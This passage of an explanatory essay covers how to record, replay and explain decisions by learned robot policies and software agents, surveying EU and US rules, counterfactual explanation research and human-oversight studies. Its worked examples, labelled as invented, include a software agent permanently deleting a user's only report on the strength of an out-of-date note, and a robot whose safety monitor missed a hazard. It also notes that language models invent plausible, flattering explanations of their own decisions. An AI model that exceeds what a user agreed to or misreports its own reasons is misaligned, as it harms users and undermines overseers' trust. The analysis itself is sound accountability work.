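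Under Article 19, providers must keep any of these logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, according to an aai-institute guide. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. If the kitchen robot stores its log only in the resident's home, neither the resident nor the manufacturer may be required to keep it.

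These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers new units of the same model, so a manufacturer could keep selling an unchanged design without these logs.

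Many robots count as machinery, which the same regulation moved out of the main regime. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act articles they must reflect include those on record-keeping and on how long providers keep logs, but not Article 26, on deployers. Until then, EUROGIP notes, the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements remain fully applicable, although no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet. Those requirements apply from January 2027 and include a duty to record data on safety-related decisions in certain machines with self-evolving behaviour, and to keep the data for a year. Lawyers may disagree about whether this duty covers a policy that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

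Road vehicles have older and more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver. It requires the car to record when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. UN Regulation No. 160 requires an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. These records are good for establishing whether the person or the car was driving, but they contain nothing like the changing labels in the Tempe log.

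The United States has concentrated on reporting. Since 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or certain driver-assistance systems, was in use within 30 seconds before impact. The version of the order that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The reports describe the circumstances of a crash, but the order does not specify what the car must store, so the quality of an investigation still depends on what the company chose to record.

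### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Storage cost is probably the smallest objection to keeping detailed records. The weights are also cheap to store. A policy with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a developer could keep every version it released on a few disks.

Privacy is harder, because a home robot's log contains video of the inside of somebody's home, including children and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. A software agent's log contains a copy of every email and document the agent opened, and Li, Li and Li mention access tokens and session data that leak through logs. Blurring faces or deleting names would protect people, but it also changes the input, so the policy may act differently in a replay. A more promising approach is to store the exact images encrypted on the robot, delete them after a few days, and release them only after an accident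 and with the resident's consent.

The owner can delete an image without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains the image's hash instead of the image itself. For short items such as names, the system should add random characters before hashing, or someone could guess a name by hashing a list of likely ones and looking for a match.

Deletion destroys evidence, and the person with the most interest in deleting it may be the one at fault. The EU regulation lets the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems for the Commission, order companies to retain data and documents that the Office considers necessary. After a household accident, a comparable order would be useful only if it reached the manufacturer within days.

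Companies also have commercial reasons to keep weights and logs from outsiders. In Tempe, the NTSB depended on Uber to supply the data and produce the playback. An independent laboratory could hold the weights under a confidentiality agreement, or the company could run the replay itself while investigators choose the inputs. In either case, the fingerprint in the log lets investigators confirm that the tested file is the one that ran on the robot. NHTSA's order lets companies mark the software version and their description of a crash as confidential, so the public may learn of a crash without learning what the car did.

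US law bars parties from using an NTSB report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so an injured person's lawyers need their own access to the underlying records.

### Replaying a decision and explaining it

If the investigator replays the kitchen robot's step from 19:42:03 with the recorded images and random numbers, the policy will again output a plan to carry the bowl to the hob. This confirms that the record is complete, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose the hob.

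The replay helps explain the decision when the investigator changes something. A simple start is to keep the images and draw new random numbers 200 times. If the arm heads for the hob in 190 plans, the policy has a strong tendency to put bowls there, and the engineer should look at its training. If it does so in 4, the resident was unlucky, and the same small risk exists in every kitchen where the scene looks similar. The investigator can't distinguish these cases using only the recorded run, because it is a single draw.

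Replaying a saved step also lets the investigator test changes to the lamp, the bowl or the activations before anyone rebuilds the kitchen. Edited images may contain artifacts that were absent from the training data, so physical trials should still confirm any important result. The replay also produces only the next plan, so the team needs the real robot or a simulator to find out where the bowl would have ended up.

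Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish stories that rationalise an outcome from explanations that provide testable evidence about why an agent acted as it did. An outsider can test the claim "The robot did not react to the lamp" if they can rerun the decision with the lamp removed. If the manufacturer keeps the claim but deletes the images, nobody can check it.

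## What should an account of a learned decision contain?

After investigators replay the kitchen robot's plans, someone has to write up the results for the resident, the engineer and the regulator. An account is the full statement they receive about one decision, covering what happened, why, on what evidence and who answers for it. Lawyers, psychologists and engineers have proposed what such a statement should contain, mostly with loan refusals or court rulings in mind. These proposals are harder to apply to a robot that plans twice a second from camera images.

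### Factors and counterfactuals

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, studied when American law makes people explain their decisions. They conclude that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the result, so it should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
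- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

An examiner can answer some questions about a learned decision without looking inside the network. If a lender's model refuses a loan, for example, the examiner can change only the applicant's race and run the model again. If the result changes, race played a part in the decision, and the law requires no further detail.

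Doshi-Velez and colleagues also show how to score an explanation. They treat it as a simple rule e that stands beside the network f. For a decision about input x, the rule is faithful if

e(x′) = f(x′) for inputs x′ close to x

Suppose the proposed explanation is the rule "the robot uses the hob when the worktop is full". Investigators could alter the kitchen in 100 small ways and compare the rule's prediction with the robot's choice each time. If the two matched 92 times, the explanation would be 92% faithful for kitchens like this one. A regulator could then set a minimum faithfulness score.

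Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the person affected, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In their example, a lender tells a loan applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, although Wachter and colleagues think that several different ones are often more useful. The lender can give these explanations without revealing the model.

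The smallest pixel change that would alter a network's decision is usually useless as an explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines why counterfactual explanations of deep networks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a network go wrong. For the melted bowl, "The bowl would have gone in the sink if 300 pixels had been slightly greener" could be true without helping anyone. A useful counterfactual has to change something in the kitchen, for example by clearing the worktop, covering the warning lamp or swapping the bowl for a saucepan.

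Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect explanations to be straightforward when developers know the relevant terms in advance, and hard when the terms emerge only in a lawsuit. Image editing has probably made the second case easier, because investigators who have the original images can now test the effect of something no developer listed, such as a lamp.

Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals describe a change that would have altered the result, but the most important fact about the melted bowl may be a change that would not have. If the robot puts the bowl on the hob whether the lamp is lit or dark, the lamp had no effect when it should have had one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' question about the main factors in a decision covers this, since a court has to consider a child's interests in a custody case and a lender ought to check a credit report. An account should therefore also list the factors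 that should have affected the decision but didn't.

### Why the hob and not the sink?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and find statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, adds that a question with a foil is often easier to answer, because the explainer only has to give the difference between the two cases.

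People can ask about the same movement with different alternatives, or foils, in mind. The resident may ask why the robot used the hob instead of the worktop, and the answer may be that the worktop was full. The engineer may ask why it used this hob when it should have used only a cold one, and the answer may be that the lamp had no effect on its choice. Both answers can be correct, but an account that gave only the resident's answer would miss the fault that needs repair.

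### Which moment was the decision?

A lender decides once, but the kitchen robot made eight new plans between first heading for the hob and letting go of the bowl. An investigator can replay each plan with fresh random numbers to find when the choice became firm. Suppose in 200 replays of the plan at 19:42:03.31, the arm heads for the hob 130 times and the sink 70 times. In 200 replays of the plan made half a second later, it heads for the hob 184 times, and for the plan half a second after that, 199 times. Then the choice was still open at 03.31 and nearly settled a second later.

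The release at 07.74 was also a decision, because the robot could have kept its gripper closed. By then the arm was above the ring, and the lamp may have been easier to detect, or the bowl may have hidden it. The account should cover both the choice of the hob and the failure to turn back.

Another approach explains the whole run instead of a chosen moment. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. After a crash, they remove all the obstacles and look for a sufficient explanation, which is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the same type of crash when put back.

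They also give each obstacle a degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of obstacles, including that one, whose removal would prevent the crash. If removing one obstacle prevents the crash, its responsibility is 1. If two obstacles would each have caused the crash alone, only removing both prevents it, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. This handles cases like this, where the simple test "would it have happened without this?" finds no cause.

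Trying every combination of 20 obstacles would take about a million runs, so a research team uses estimated responsibility to guide the search. *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that this cuts the computation by orders of magnitude. According to the article, the team also says that something the car detected miles earlier may have started the chain of events.

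*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, 2026) extends the method to account for the size of a change. Moving an obstacle five centimetres or two metres may prevent a crash, but the car failed more narrowly if five centimetres was enough.

In the kitchen example, this method could show that a full worktop and a free hob were enough to reproduce the accident with everything else cleared away. Its main limit is that it assumes only the surroundings vary between runs. A policy that draws random numbers breaks that assumption, so investigators would need many runs for each combination of conditions.

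### Tracing the process behind the robot

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the account to events before the decision. Kroll uses "traceability" to cover how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. For the melted bowl, this includes the choice of training data, the tests before release and the decision to sell the robot without a temperature sensor, none of which a counterfactual about the worktop would reveal.

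A complete record of a decision doesn't establish whether the action was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on software agents, points out that standards define traceability ambitiously, for example as the degree to which each part of a product establishes its reason for existing, but that the record doesn't show whether the reason is good. A person has to make that judgement and put their name to it.

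The draft standard P7001 sets transparency levels for each audience. IEEE (2021) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. The table gives the draft's levels for robots, as Winfield and colleagues summarise them.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs |
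| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools to visualise the log |

An end-to-end robot can easily reach level 2 for investigators. Level 3 is harder, because a network that outputs only joint movements exposes no high-level decisions to record. Each investigator level includes the ones below it, so such a robot cannot get past level 2.

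Users' levels are not cumulative, and a developer could now add a "why did you just do that?" function by connecting a language model to the robot. The robot might then score 3 for users and 2 for investigators, even if nobody had checked that its answers were true. Winfield and colleagues' definition of transparency should rule this out, because it requires honest information relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but an assessor who checks only that the function exists would miss the problem.

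### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override it and stop it, and that they can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither article entitles an injured person to an explanation.

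Article 86 does give affected people a right to one, but with narrow limits:

- The person must be subject to a decision that a deployer made on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- The system must be on the Act's Annex III list, which includes uses in hiring, credit and policing. The right excludes systems for critical infrastructure, although they are on the list.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly strongly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
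- Other EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the resident with the burned hand could not, because household robots are not on the list and a private home has no deployer in the Act's sense.

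Data protection law offers a little more to people whom computers assess. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. That would not help someone whose bowl has been melted either.

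The resident's best route may be the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that under such strict liability, the reasons for a design don't affect whether the victim gets compensation. The resident could therefore win compensation without an explanation, but the robot might continue to melt bowls.

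Some European legal scholars argue that the law should require self-driving cars to be designed to be explainable. Such a rule would need a test of whether an explanation reflects how the car reached its decision, or manufacturers could comply by producing explanations that are merely plausible.

### An account of the melted bowl

Together, these sources support an account with about ten elements. A log records the events, the instruction and permissions, the evidence the robot had, and what its safeguards did. Replays and trials show which factors affected the decision, which should have but didn't, what would have changed the outcome, and how typical the behaviour is. The last two elements are what remains unknown and who is answerable for the decision. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, observes that answerability depends on a chain of human responsibility, so the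 account has to name the people or organisations who are answerable.

Each statement also needs a label. "Recorded" means a log or document contains it. "Tested" means somebody changed something, reran the policy and compared the results. "Inferred" means a person concluded it from other evidence. Without labels, a reader can't tell whether "the robot used the hob because the worktop was full" comes from 200 replays or a guess. The results in this account are invented.

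| Element | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The gripper opened at 19:42:07.74 and released a plastic bowl onto a hot ring. The bowl melted and burned a resident's hand. | Time and movement recorded, heat of the ring inferred from the lamp |
| Instruction and permissions | "Clear the table", at 19:36:02. Apart from a collision rule, nothing limited where the robot could put things. | Recorded |
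| Evidence available | Three images for each plan. The lamp is about two pixels wide in the network's input. No temperature sensor. | Recorded |
| What mattered | The full worktop. In 200 replays of the plan at 19:42:03.31, the arm headed for the hob 130 times, but only 6 times with the worktop edited clear. | Tested |
| What should have mattered but didn't | The lamp (128 of 200 with it edited out) and the plastic (133 of 200 with a steel saucepan instead) | Tested |
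| What would have changed the outcome | Free space. In physical trials the robot used the hob 33 times in 50 with the worktop full and once in 50 with it clear. A heat sensor with a shield would also have stopped the release. | Space tested, shield inferred |
| How usual it is | In 40 other kitchens with a full worktop and a lit lamp, the robot put plastic on the hot ring in 22. The release tests included no such case. | Tested and recorded |
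| What the safeguards did | The collision rule changed nothing. The monitor's failure score was 0.08, below its threshold of 0.31. No safeguard covered heat. | Recorded |
| What nobody knows | Whether the network detected the lamp, and which training examples led it to use hobs | Neither recorded nor tested |
| Who answers | The manufacturer, whose safety manager approved this software version | Approval recorded, liability inferred |

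With only 200 replays in each condition, the lamp test could miss a true effect of up to about ten percentage points. The team should repeat the physical trials with the lamp covered before the engineer relies on the result.

The resident should be able to get the table but doesn't need to start with it. Following Miller, a first answer would be short and respond to the question they actually asked:

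"The robot put your bowl on the hob instead of the worktop because the worktop was full. In our tests, the warning lamp made no clear difference to what the robot did. It made the same mistake in about half of the similar kitchens we tried. We don't know whether it failed to detect the lamp or detected it and carried on. We approved this robot for sale without testing for hot surfaces, and our safety manager is responsible for answering your claim."

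### An account of the deleted report

The same form works for the software agents that tidied a project folder and deleted the only copy of a report. The test results are again invented.

| Element | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agent B deleted the report in "drafts". No other copy existed. | Recorded |
| Instruction and permissions | The user asked agent A to tidy the folder. Agent A told agent B to remove duplicates and let it delete files in "drafts". | Recorded |
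| Evidence available | An out-of-date note that placed the final report in the archive. Agent B did not open the archive. | Recorded |
| What mattered | The note. Agent B deleted the report in 46 of 50 reruns with it and in 2 of 50 without it. | Tested |
| What would have changed the outcome | A rule that made agent B find the second copy before deleting the first (no deletions in 50 reruns) | Tested |
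| What the safeguards did | The permission check allowed the deletion because the file was in "drafts". | Recorded |
| What nobody knows | How often agent B acts on out-of-date notes in other folders | Neither recorded nor tested |
| Who answers | The company that runs the agents and let them delete files permanently | Inferred |

Realistic counterfactuals are easier to create here because removing the note from the agent's input leaves ordinary text, whereas removing a lamp from an image can leave traces. The team must still restore the folder to its earlier state before each rerun.

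The user gave agent A permission, and agent A passed it to agent B. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes a principle from NIST, the American standards institute, that it should be possible to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they were taken. This record meets that principle because it leads back to the user. But the user asked for a tidy folder and never agreed to lose the report, so the account has to explain who thought it acceptable for an agent to delete files permanently based on a note.

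### Do explanations improve oversight?

An account is useful if it helps its readers make better decisions, and in experiments explanations often fail to do this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations led to no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

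Being able to read a model in full can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could read its formula were better at predicting what a small version would output, but worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Winfield and colleagues cite another study in which explanation tools led to overconfidence in a model.

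Two other studies suggest how to do better. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with AI advice. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for instance by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. People liked these designs least, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

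These participants sat at screens and had time to think. *Explainability in Automated Driving* argues that existing methods show causes and effects but neglect the changing mental state of the person supervising the car. In the Concept-Wrapper Network study, explanations helped mainly when the self-driving car's behaviour was surprising, but participants watched recordings, which is less demanding than supervising a moving car.

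The maze result is probably the most relevant to accounts written after an accident. A reader can easily check a claim if the account shows the original and edited images side by side, with the robot's planned path drawn on each. A paragraph of fluent reasons is much harder to check.

### Do people have to explain themselves this well?

If a human cleaner put a bowl on a hot ring and said "I didn't notice the lamp", most people would accept that explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, and that American courts can't compel juries to explain their inferences. They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain their decisions when the law would require a person to, and to a similar standard.

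Investigators can get better evidence about a machine's decision than about a person's. They can rerun a machine from a saved plan 200 times, which is roughly like putting a human cleaner back in the same kitchen each time with no memory of the accident. Software also feels no social pressure to give a flattering answer, although a language model trained to please people may still give one. Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself* objects to relying on a model's explanations because models are very good at inventing plausible reasons. That is a good reason not to use a model's own story as the account of its decision, but investigators can still test what changed its behaviour.

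A cleaner's lapse affects one home, but every robot with the same software has the same tendency, so explaining one robot's mistake can prevent many accidents. A cleaner can also apologise, pay for the damage or lose the job, whereas when a robot makes a mistake, somebody has to establish which people are responsible.

Some of the records demanded of robots would only make their decisions as explainable as a person's. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis later, even if nobody asked at the time. A robot's decision can be explained later only if its developers decided in advance to store the inputs.

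The objection is stronger when it concerns the burden of explaining decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare junior doctors, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, with experienced ones, who mostly don't because their time is worth more and they make fewer errors. Strictly requiring explanations could also lead developers to reject a safer policy because it is harder to explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that people should owe an explanation if a decision affected somebody else, knowing about an error would allow compensation or prevention, and there is some reason to suspect an error.

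A robot that replans twice a second makes 57,600 plans in an eight-hour day, and almost none of them would meet these three conditions, though the plan that sent the bowl to the hob does. The manufacturer therefore needs to write very few accounts, but it has to keep the inputs to every plan for a while.
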